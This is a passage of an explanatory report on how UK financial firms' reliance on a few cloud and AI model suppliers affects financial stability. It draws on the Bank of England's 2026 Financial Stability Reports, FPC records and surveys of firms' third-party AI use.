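# AI and cloud supplier concentration as a risk to UK financial stability: the Bank of England's July 2026 warning

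## UK financial firms, their technology suppliers and the authorities

UK banks, insurers and trading firms rent much of their computing power, and a growing share of their artificial intelligence (AI), from a few technology companies. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) that a security flaw, a break-in or a protective shutdown "at a common supplier could affect several institutions at once". The Bank also saw a risk that firms using similar AI models for trading might make similar trades.

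### The layers beneath a fraud check

When someone pays with a NatWest debit card, the bank has to decide whether the cardholder or a thief is paying before the payment goes through. Fraud is rare. InfoQ (2025) reported that about 1 in 10,000 transactions is fraudulent at Monzo, a UK digital bank. NatWest uses fraud detection software from Featurespace, which gives the payment a risk score that NatWest then runs through its own rules. If the payment looks suspicious, the customer gets a text message and can approve or decline it. According to Featurespace, its software cut NatWest's false alarms from 11 to 8 for every real fraud.

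The payment waits while this happens. Engineers at Monzo write that a similar platform first picks which checks to run (a bank transfer may need different ones from a card payment) and then loads the facts those checks need. It has to do this for millions of transactions a day with almost no delay. If a fraud check stops responding, it therefore disrupts payments very quickly, unless the bank has decided in advance to let them through unscreened.

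The score and the text message depend on several layers of supply. The bottom layer consists of chips, which do the arithmetic, and the data centres that house and power them. A cloud provider rents out that computing power, along with storage and software, so its customers don't have to own the machines. The AI model, which runs on the cloud, is a program that has learned from past data to predict something, here whether a payment is fraudulent. An application turns the model into a tool that staff or customers can use. The top layer is the bank's own process, which consists of the rules and people that act on the model's output.

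Public accounts of two UK firms' fraud tools give names for these layers. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* describes the arrangement at Revolut, a London-based financial technology company that NVIDIA supplies with chips. UKTN (2025) reported how a tool at Starling, a digital bank, checks online adverts for signs of a scam when customers upload them.

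| Layer | Revolut's fraud detection | Starling's scam checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Nvidia's Hopper chips | Google's data centres |
| Cloud | Nebius | Google Cloud |
| AI model | PRAGMA, which Revolut built with Nvidia staff | Google's Gemini |
| Application | Revolut's own | Scam Intelligence, inside Starling's app |
| The bank's own process | Revolut's handling of suspect payments | Starling's risk assessment, then the customer's choice |

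Google supplies three of Starling's five layers. Starling kept using Gemini and Google Cloud when it later extended its checks to romance and investment fraud, according to The Paypers.

Featurespace, Nebius and Google are third parties, the regulators' term for outside suppliers that a financial firm depends on for a service. A firm's reliance on its third parties' own suppliers is an indirect dependence. Mastercard, for example, is training a large model on card payments and plans to build it into its fraud and security tools. Flinter (2026), in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, names Nvidia and the data software company Databricks as partners in the work, and Nvidia also names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A bank that relied on the model's fraud scores would depend on all three companies, possibly without a contract with any of them.

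Suppliers also change owners. NatWest first engaged Featurespace in 2019. The card network Visa completed its purchase of Featurespace in December 2024, according to Visa's *Clients around the world will experience superior fraud detection and risk-scoring solutions* (2024). NatWest now gets its fraud scores from a Visa business without having switched supplier.

Counting a bank's cloud suppliers can also overstate its protection against losing one of them. In 2022, Monzo ran its live banking systems on AWS and its data systems on Google Cloud (Monzo, 2022). The two providers did different jobs, and neither was automatically a backup for the other.

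### Why firms buy these services

The most obvious reason firms use outside AI suppliers is cost. According to its testimonial in Google Cloud's *Starling puts the power of AI in customers' hands*, Starling "lacked the infrastructure to support the necessary data science work", but built Scam Intelligence in four weeks once it had Google's tools. The testimonial is marketing and gives a favourable account, but broader evidence points the same way. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that outside suppliers provided a third of all reported AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The Bank expected this dependence to keep growing as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper.

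A large dataset helps most when the examples a model needs to learn from are rare. At Monzo's rate of fraud, a million payments contain only about a hundred frauds. Mastercard is training its model on billions of payments and plans to use hundreds of billions, far more than any one UK bank handles.

A large enough firm can still build its own AI model, as Revolut did. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained a model on 24 billion events from 26 million user records by hiding parts of each customer's history and having the model fill in the gaps. Revolut then adapted it to six tasks, including fraud detection and credit scoring. The paper reports that the adapted model outperformed the single-purpose models used for comparison, but gives only relative gains because the absolute figures are commercially sensitive.

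Building its own model removed Revolut's dependence on an outside model supplier. The company still relied on outside suppliers for chips and cloud services, and four of the paper's fourteen authors work at Nvidia. Sharing one model also created a new risk inside Revolut, since a fault in it could affect all six jobs.

Security is another reason firms buy technology from outside suppliers. A large cloud provider can afford more specialists and faster repairs than a mid-sized insurer can. More recently, frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, have become good at finding flaws in software, and firms want to use them to defend their own systems. The Bank of England pointed out that if firms come to rely on a handful of AI model providers for this work, their defences become a new channel for concentration risk, the danger that arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers.

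A bank also cannot own a frontier model, because developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) confidential and give customers access only through a chat page or an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. If the developer's service goes down, the bank has no local copy to fall back on. The main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Bank of England cited evidence that these trailed the best closed models by only four to eight months. A bank that can accept a slightly older model can therefore reduce its dependence on closed-model developers, although it still needs chips and somewhere to run the model.

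The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the UK government's website on 14 July, says that banks that want to stay competitive have "no viable option" except a few global AI and cloud providers. That seems too strong for narrow jobs such as fraud screening, since Revolut and Monzo have both built their own models. It is more accurate for general-purpose models, and for cloud and computing power, where three suppliers held 79% of the relationships that firms reported in a 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

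In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and the Bank of England put this down largely to models from outside suppliers. If a model starts behaving oddly, a bank that only partly understands it will find it harder to tell whether the bank itself is at fault.

### Systemic risk, shocks and amplifiers

The financial system allows people and businesses to "make payments, borrow, save, invest and insure against risks", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025). A risk is systemic when it threatens those services across the economy, not just the health of a single firm.

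If one bank's fraud software goes wrong and blocks good payments, many of its customers can use another card, and other banks carry on as normal. If ten banks use the same software and it goes wrong, the other card may fail too, shops lose sales, and all ten banks need help from the same supplier's engineers at once. The disruption is wider because the banks share software, even if none of them was more careless than the single bank in the first case.

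Trouble can spread through the financial system when firms share a supplier. It can also spread because banks lend to and trade with one another, so a firm that cannot pay its debts leaves others short of money. The two routes can combine, for instance if a supplier's outage stops a firm from making payments that others are relying on.

Financial authorities distinguish a shock, the event that starts the trouble, from an amplifier, a feature of the system that makes the trouble larger or faster. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the system as a whole, wants a system able to "absorb rather than amplify shocks", according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026).

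Earlier in 2026, hedge funds' borrowing amplified a shock that had nothing to do with AI. War in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, and oil hovered around $100 a barrel for several months, against an average of about $68 over the previous decade. Yields on gilts, which are UK government bonds, rose sharply, and their prices fell. Hedge funds that had used borrowed money then cut their positions, which the FPC found made the moves in gilt yields bigger. Such amplification makes a crisis more likely but not certain, and the gilt market coped, partly because the repo market, where investors borrow cash against bonds, kept working.

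The same distinction applies to technology. An outage at a cloud provider is a shock, and how far the damage spreads depends on how many firms rely on that provider and how long they would need to move elsewhere. In trading, AI itself may amplify a shock. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported in November that the FPC was looking at how AI systems responding to similar information could make market swings larger. Regulators cannot prevent every outage, but they may be able to limit how many firms an outage reaches.

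### Who does what

Five public bodies share responsibility for this in the UK.

- The Bank of England is the central bank. It sets interest rates, issues banknotes, operates the system through which banks settle large payments, and has a legal objective to protect financial stability.
- The FPC identifies and monitors systemic risks and acts to remove or reduce them. It has existed in law since April 2013.
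- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Its concern is whether each one is sound enough to survive trouble.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is separate from the Bank. It regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and it promotes competition.
- The Treasury is the finance ministry. It leads on the legislation that decides which businesses the regulators may oversee.

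The deputy governor who runs the PRA and the chief executive of the FCA both sit on the FPC, and a Treasury official attends without a vote.

These arrangements developed around financial firms, so the PRA could question NatWest about a supplier but did not supervise the supplier itself. That began to change in July 2026, when cloud providers came under direct scrutiny through the critical third parties regime, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026). The regime covers suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten UK financial stability.

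### The Financial Stability Report

The FPC must by law publish a Financial Stability Report twice each calendar year, and the report goes to Parliament. It covers the main risks to the UK financial system, how well the system could withstand them, what the committee is doing about them and how far its earlier actions have worked. The report is the committee's judgement, based on market data, surveys and conversations with firms, and much of it concerns things that might happen.

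The July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* runs to more than 120 pages and covers topics from oil prices to household debt. The Financial Policy Committee agreed its view at a meeting on 26 June, and the Bank published the record of that meeting on 7 July. The previous edition came out on 2 December 2025, and the Bank scheduled the next for 26 November 2026.

Two chapters of the July edition deal with AI. One covers the investment boom, including AI companies' share prices and borrowing, and how a fall in either would affect lenders and investors. The other, on frontier AI, is mostly about cyber attacks but also contains the warning about shared suppliers.

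## What the Bank of England said in July 2026

The Bank set out its view of AI on 7 July in three documents: the Financial Stability Report, the record of the FPC's June meeting, and Governor Bailey's opening remarks to journalists, *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2026). In all three, the Bank warned that AI was adding to the risks facing the UK financial system. It warned about relying on a few AI model providers only in the full report, in a single sentence.

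### What the Bank was most and least sure of

The Bank attached no probabilities to its claims about frontier AI, but its wording puts them in a fairly clear order.

The Bank of England was most confident about the risk from cyber attacks. Frontier AI models can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, and the Bank cited test results showing how quickly they were improving. METR, an independent research organisation, estimated that the latest models could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that would take a human expert 16 hours. In 2020 the best models could only manage tasks that would take an expert a few seconds. The FPC called the recent progress "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability". In a Bank survey from the first half of 2026, before developers had announced the latest models, 82% of respondents from financial firms already put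 cyber attack among their top five risks.

The Bank acknowledged that the tests have limits. The models attacked simulated networks that nobody was defending, so the results don't show that AI can break into a well-defended bank without help. The FPC was more cautious in the Bank's record of the June meeting, judging that the advances "could pose material risks".

The Bank of England described three scenarios for the contest between attackers and defenders. In all three, it expected firms to patch live software, meaning change it to fix flaws, faster and more often, with more errors as a result. The Bank did not qualify this prediction with "could". A rushed patch can itself cause an outage, so a bank could have more outages even if no attacker got in.

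The Bank was less sure about shared suppliers. In its middle scenario, the largest firms strengthen their defences while others lag behind, and the Bank warned that trouble at a common supplier could then affect several institutions. It was more worried here about companies that run other firms' IT, smaller shared suppliers, widely used software components, and sectors such as telecoms than about the technology giants. In June, the FPC similarly said that the authorities should assess how much resilience to expect from smaller technology providers as well as the largest.

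In the Bank's best-case scenario, defenders use frontier AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers. As a side effect, firms could come to rely on "a handful of frontier AI providers" to find and fix their flaws, which the Bank wrote could be "a new channel of concentration risk". The Bank did not claim that firms already relied on these providers in this way.

The Bank put trading last, and described the channels beyond cyber risk as "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative". According to the evidence at the time, trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and did not let it trade freely. AI could make firms trade alike only if the systems got better at financial decisions and beat existing models in tests, firms then let them influence real trades, and the systems at different firms reacted to news in similar ways. The Bank thought this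 plausible enough to study in a simulated market, in an experiment called Project Logos.

### Would shocks spread faster?

In its July report, the Bank warned that firms share suppliers and that trouble at one supplier could reach many firms. A popular summary of the report is that dependence on a few AI providers will make shocks spread faster. "Will" is too strong, because the Bank wrote "could" and tied the claim to particular scenarios. "A few AI providers" is also misleading, because the Bank used similar words only about cyber defence, and its main worry about shared suppliers included many small companies.

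"Faster" has the least support. When the Bank wrote about speed, it was mostly about how quickly attackers could exploit flaws and firms would have to fix them. It also thought that disruption in energy or telecoms could quickly reach finance, and that AI might change how fast traders react to news. None of these is a claim that having few suppliers speeds up a shock.

A shared supplier mainly makes a disruption wider, as with the ten banks that used the same fraud software. This is a common failure, in which one fault stops several firms at once because they share the part that failed. The fault does not have to spread from one firm to the next. How quickly the harm then grows depends on how long each bank can manage without the software.

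UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, gave its members a more accurate account. It listed the shared dependencies the FPC raised, including telecoms, energy and frontier AI providers, and noted that the Bank also expected important technology suppliers outside the critical third parties regime to be resilient.

The press conference did not cover the warning about reliance on a few suppliers. Bailey talked about share prices, borrowed money in stock markets and AI companies' debt, then raised cyber risk as "one final point" on AI. News coverage the same day had a similar emphasis. Taaffe-Maguire (2026), in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*, reported threats from a possible stock market bubble, weaker cybersecurity and AI companies' increasingly opaque debt.

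### Suppliers, shares and debt

Part of the confusion comes from the word "concentration". TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported that Bailey's August letter to G20 finance officials cited concentration, meaning concentrated investments. The Bank's warnings about AI involve three kinds of concentration, which would cause harm in different ways.

| Concentration in | Companies involved | How it could harm UK finance |
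|---|---|---|
| Supply | Cloud providers, AI model providers and smaller shared suppliers | A failure stops services at several financial firms |
| Share indices | AI-related companies, mostly in the US and East Asia | A fall in their shares causes losses and makes credit dearer |
| Borrowing | Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Disappointing profits make their debts harder to repay |

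The Bank of England said that AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in June 2026, up from a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's stock markets, so its AI companies accounted for roughly a quarter of the value of all the world's listed shares. UK indices contain far fewer AI companies.

AI only partly explains why shares look expensive. Bailey showed that a measure of S&P 500 companies' earnings relative to their share prices had fallen to levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. Without the 30 companies most affected by AI, the measure was still around its lowest since 2007.

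Bank of England staff modelled a 45% fall in US shares over six quarters, triggered by investors losing faith in AI's profits. In this scenario, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, with more expensive credit accounting for about half of the fall and lower share prices for about 36%.

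That would be a serious downturn, but UK banks had already come through stress tests that covered economic damage on this scale. The Bank concluded that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. But in the scenario, investors could still buy and sell UK and US government bonds normally, and the Bank warned that the consequences could be worse if they couldn't. Hedge funds that had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further.

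The worry about debt is newer. The five borrowers in the table are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. In December 2025, analysts expected them to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 the forecast was over $1 trillion, more than the companies could pay for out of their own earnings. They issued more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. At the end of 2025 they owed 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe), but by early May they accounted for over 15% of the new debt issued in 2026.

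The Bank of England gave several reasons why this could go wrong. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre can become outdated sooner if it can't support the latest chips. Some technology companies also invest in AI companies that then buy their products, which can make sales look healthier than demand from outside customers would justify. However, most hyperscalers had low debts and high credit ratings, and investors had readily bought their bonds. The Bank thought the modest amount of debt outstanding at the start of 2026 had helped contain the risk, but that the risk was now building fast.

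Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, appear in all three concentrations because they rent out cloud services, are among the most valuable companies in the S&P 500, and borrow heavily to build data centres. The risks work separately. A fall in Amazon's share price does not shut down its cloud service, AWS, whose outages can stop payments even when the shares are rising. But problems in one area could affect another, though probably more slowly. AI model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on computing power that the hyperscalers build, so if lenders stopped financing new data centres, AI services could eventually become scarcer or more expensive for banks.

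### How the Bank's position changed

The FPC was already worried about suppliers before July 2026. Using a framework it published in April 2025 as *Financial Stability in Focus*, it had been assessing AI under four headings: AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, operational problems at AI service providers, and cyber attacks from outside. The July report's warnings about suppliers, trading and cyber attacks all fit within that framework.

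According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps with little human help) in payments and markets. Supervisors were already concerned about concentration among AI service providers, according to *FPC's April Warning*, a legal commentary from The Corporate Law Journal.

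The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank, had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), on the day the record came out. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, also criticised the Treasury, saying that the powers to oversee critical third parties were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", as Insurance Journal reported on 17 April in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

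The Bank mainly changed its view of cyber risk between April and July. At a hearing on 14 July, published as the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bailey said that Anthropic's Mythos model had "really kicked this off back in April" and that even Anthropic's staff had been surprised by how much the model had improved. Bailey named frontier AI's effect on cyber attacks as one of two main reasons why risks to financial stability had risen since January. At the press conference a week earlier, the governor had left this effect until last when discussing AI.

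Bailey was much less worried about AI trading for itself, which was "still more talk than actuality". One obstacle was that an AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot hold it responsible for breaking a client's instructions, as it can a human agent. Bailey thought the bank would probably be liable for whatever its AI did, but stressed that this was not a lawyer's opinion. Such liability would give banks a good reason to keep their AI under control.

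At the hearing, the MP Bobby Dean also asked whether the Bank could see inside the four companies about to come under the critical third parties regime. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, replied that the companies were very open to discussion and that this was not a worry. Supervision was only just beginning, so his answer was based on earlier conversations with the companies, not inspections.

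The August letter to the G20 kept the focus on cyber attacks. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quoted Bailey's warning that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders". *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (Slashdot, 2026) reported the concern that AI would make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to carry out at scale.

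By November the Bank was firmer about the risk from suppliers. In July it had written that trouble at a common supplier "could" affect "several" institutions. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as evidence that "disruption at a single provider can affect many firms at once". In July the Bank had also tied its warning about a handful of AI model providers to cyber defence. The FPC now said more broadly that AI adoption "deepens these dependencies and creates new ones". It included this in its headline judgements, and the opening summary of the Bank's November report puts it briefly: "Common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption."

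The Bank's basic view of supplier concentration stayed the same, but the Bank became more certain of it and gave the subject more prominence. The outages are good evidence that one provider can disrupt many firms, but weaker evidence of a threat to the whole system, because the FPC judged at the same meeting that the UK financial system had been resilient.

The FPC's view of AI trading changed less. Business Quarter reported that the committee still saw limited use of agentic AI in systemically important work. In a survey published in October, 22% of firms said they had AI agents with some conditional autonomy, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. The committee added a concern that AI agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. That speed would come from customers and firms handing decisions to AI, regardless of how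 many suppliers there were.

In November, the Bank estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts exceeded $4 trillion, including off-balance-sheet commitments. The Bank had seen little sign in July that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow, but by November it thought AI investment might be helping to push up interest rates around the world.

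AI shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. The Bank of England found that the effect on other markets was limited. This is consistent with its July view that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability, although these losses were much smaller than the 45% fall in its scenario.

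The European Central Bank (ECB) warned more bluntly that month, in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" was adding to operational risk. The ECB described this reliance as already present, whereas the Bank of England had said in July that reliance on a handful of AI model providers might develop. ECB researchers also found that firms using the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different jobs, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, a bank that uses a model to screen payments and an asset manager that uses the same model to pick shares could run into trouble at the same time.

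## How concentrated the supply of cloud services and AI models is

Every two years the Bank of England and the FCA survey UK financial firms about their use of AI. The fourth survey, from October 2026, found that outside suppliers now provide just over half of firms' most important AI systems, and that three companies dominate cloud computing. The evidence on AI models is more limited, and much of it comes from firms outside the UK.

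### What UK firms reported

The Bank of England and the FCA made the survey voluntary. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) encouraged all firms to respond before it closed on 31 July. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. 凤凰网 pointed out that the firms supplied the figures themselves. The regulators described the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not a comprehensive assessment.

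Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, compared the main results with those from 2024.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all AI systems | 16% | about 7% |

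The share of all AI systems supplied by third parties has more than doubled in four years, from 17% in 2022, though most of the rise came before 2024.

The second row of percentages matters more for financial stability. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England defined materiality as a system's impact, such as the number of customers it affects, its importance to business decisions or its possible effect on the firm's solvency. Each firm rated its own systems. In 2024, third-party systems were about as likely to be high-materiality as in-house ones. The 2026 percentages imply that about 10% of third-party systems were high-materiality, compared with about 5% of in-house ones.

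High-materiality systems fell as a share of the total, but Wraight reported that their number rose. The number from third parties must therefore have grown by at least half. The number of firms responding grew by two-thirds, though, so the typical firm may have had no more high-materiality third-party systems than before.

The percentages also mostly describe the heaviest users of AI. Ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer each. For example, the overall share would be 39% if the ten biggest users bought a quarter of their systems and the other firms bought about half of theirs.

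Smaller firms probably buy more of their AI models from outside suppliers than larger firms do. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members thought smaller firms were less willing to build their own models and more comfortable relying on outside ones. The consortium is a discussion group of financial firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank and the FCA set up in 2025.

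Firms may also count their AI use cases differently. At the consortium's June meeting, one member noted that firms define "use case" inconsistently (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). If ten departments use the same chatbot, one bank might report one use case and another might report ten.

### The three largest suppliers

Three suppliers held 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships in 2026. In 2024, the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

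The cloud concentration figures of 73% for 2024 and 79% for 2026 measure slightly different things, so they don't establish that concentration rose. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three providers of cloud services, models and data, then calculated the share of all mentions that went to the three most-named providers. The 2026 figure combines cloud with other computing power and counts relationships with providers. The regulators also warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons.

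The 2024 method probably also overstated concentration. A bank that used Amazon, Microsoft, Google and two small cloud companies could list only three, so it would probably leave out the small ones.

The top three providers' cloud share was somewhat higher in 2022 than in 2024, when it was 73%. It was nearly three-quarters or more in all three surveys, with no clear trend.

The change was much larger for models, where the top three providers' share rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024. For data, the top three providers' share rose from 25% to 33% over the same period. DIGIT and Wraight give no equivalent 2026 figure for models, so the 44% figure is two years old.

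The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is more recent and names the providers. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms around the world, and 342 of them answered a question about foundation models. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, that firms can adapt to many jobs. The table gives the percentage of firms that used each provider's models.

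| Provider | All firms | Financial technology firms | Traditional firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |

The last column is the better guide to established UK banks and insurers because the sample as a whole leans towards small firms, with 37% employing 50 people or fewer. Most firms in the sample (58%) had their headquarters in emerging or developing economies, but the top three suppliers were in the same order in advanced economies, where 79% of firms used OpenAI, 50% Google and 39% Anthropic.

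Firms volunteered for this survey too, and the centre warned that those keener on AI may have been more likely to respond. It also expected the providers' positions to have changed since January.

OpenAI's 76% is the share of firms that chose it as a provider, not its market share. Firms could choose several providers and on average chose between two and three, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. If each firm's use of a provider is counted as one link, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had roughly 60% of the links. This measure is closer to the one UK regulators used in 2024, although the two surveys covered different firms and different kinds of model.

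Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in the same report that five providers accounted for over 80% of the foundation models in use. The report's counts for all respondents, including AI vendors and regulators, suggest the share is nearer 70%. Either way, most of the firms' links are to a few providers, but model supply looks less concentrated than cloud supply.

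### What a top-three share leaves out

A top-three share is the percentage of links between banks and cloud providers that are to the three most-used providers. If ten banks each name two providers, there are 20 links. If 15 of those are to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the top-three share is 75%.

Each link counts the same, however much the firm uses the service. A bank that runs its whole payments system on Amazon's cloud adds one link, and so does an insurer that only keeps old emails there. In the Cambridge survey, a firm that let one team try Claude, Anthropic's model, could count as a user in the same way as a firm that had given it to every employee.

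How much a service is used doesn't show how important it is. A fraud model may need little computing power for each payment, but customers notice within minutes if it stops. Staff can manage for a week without a tool that summarises meetings, even though it may use far more computing power. The materiality ratings help measure importance, but each firm rates the impact on itself, so a system that ten firms each rate as medium could still cause serious trouble if it failed at all ten.

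The 79% share also doesn't show how the links are divided among the three suppliers. Each could have about 26%, or one could have 70% and the other two 9% between them. A failure at the largest supplier would affect far more firms in the second case.

#### Substitutability

How much harm a failure does also depends on substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply a firm can replace one supplier with another.

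A program that sends requests to OpenAI can usually send them to Google after a few changes, but the new model will answer some questions differently. To switch, a bank that uses a model to read loan applications would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, repeat its tests and get the new system approved internally. Moving to another cloud usually takes much longer, because the bank has to transfer its data and rebuild any software that relies on the old provider's tools.

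A bank has even less choice if it buys a finished application over the internet (software as a service). The application's maker chooses the model, so the bank may have to replace the whole application to change models. The AI Consortium's workshop on concentration surveyed its members' professional contacts and found greater reliance on software as a service, according to the Bank of England's June minutes. The workshop also concluded that alternatives were limited, particularly for models and computing power.

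These conclusions come from people who know the market, but are weaker evidence than the two larger surveys because the workshop drew on a professional network rather than a representative sample, and the minutes contain no percentages. The consortium's members include employees of AWS, Microsoft and their customers, and the members' views are not the Bank's. The workshop's analysis was nearly complete in June, and the consortium planned to publish it later in the year.

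Substitutability also depends on how many firms want to switch at once. One bank leaving a failed provider may find enough capacity elsewhere, but if thirty leave together, the remaining providers may not have enough computing power for them all. Workshop participants raised this problem in February and added that the firms would be competing for the same few specialists. By June they saw the shortage of engineers and of staff who can govern and oversee AI as a possible systemic issue in its own right.

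A supplier with a small market share can be a bigger problem than a larger one whose customers could switch quickly. For example, if a niche company provides the only software that can price a certain kind of insurance, the few insurers that use it have no alternative.

#### Indirect dependence

A top-three share also leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose ten banks use five model providers, with two banks at each. The top three providers have a 60% share, and if any one provider fails, only two banks lose their model. But if four of the five providers run on the same cloud, an outage there would leave eight banks without their model.

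Each bank could sign up with a second model provider as a backup. If the eight banks on the shared cloud pick at random from the other four providers, each has a three-in-four chance of choosing one that runs on the same cloud. On average, six of the eight would still have no working model if that cloud failed. All eight could choose the one provider that runs elsewhere, but it would then have to serve ten banks instead of two, without notice.

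The example assumes that each model provider depends entirely on one cloud. Eight is the worst case, because a provider that can move its work to a second cloud would protect its customers. Finding the real number requires knowing where each provider runs its models and whether it has tested moving them.

In the Cambridge survey, about 4% of financial firms named Databricks as a cloud provider, and about 4% named Snowflake. The survey counts both as alternatives to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they sell data software that runs on those three companies' clouds. A firm that uses Databricks or Snowflake can therefore still lose service when one of the three has an outage.

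Few authorities collect the data needed to trace these links. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also surveyed 130 financial regulators and central banks worldwide and found that only a fraction gathered data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. Nearly half had no plans to start within two years. In the UK, the consortium's workshop has been working with the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body, to make AI supply chains easier to see, from chips and cloud to data and models.

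### How well firms know the systems they buy

A bank needs to know what it has bought to trace its indirect dependencies. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for the systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

In the 2024 survey, firms answered questions about all their AI together. In the 2026 survey, they answered separately about systems they had built and systems they had bought, which gives much clearer evidence for the Bank's earlier view that poor understanding comes mainly from purchased systems. Firms were judging their own knowledge and may overstate how well they understand what they built, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 53 percentage points.

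Suppliers choose to withhold some of this information. When asked about the main constraints on using third-party AI, 34% of firms chose limited transparency and 40% chose concerns about information security and operational resilience, the most common answer.

Updates make the problem worse. Members of the consortium's workshop said in February that firms had little information about how models were built or when they would change, and that suppliers often changed them at short notice. If a bank tests a model in May and the supplier changes it in June, the bank's test results describe a model it no longer uses. The same is true for every other customer that received the update.

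Banks designed many of their model-checking procedures for models whose workings they could examine. Over half of respondents (54%) said it was difficult to apply these procedures to suppliers' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provided or heavily influenced.

A bank can safely use a translation tool without knowing how the model works, provided that staff check the output and can manage without the tool. Knowing which cloud the tool runs on is more useful for outage planning, and a contract can require the supplier to disclose it. The survey's question about "deep knowledge" doesn't separate these two kinds of information, so the 24% figure doesn't measure how many firms have mapped their suppliers.

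Firms expect the risk to grow. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within one to three years. Respondents in 2024 also expected this risk to increase more than any other systemic risk from AI.

### Is competition reducing concentration?

The market is arguably already reducing this concentration. Model providers compete hard, new ones keep appearing, and open-weight models offer an alternative to closed ones. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, argues that choice and control matter more than owning the technology.

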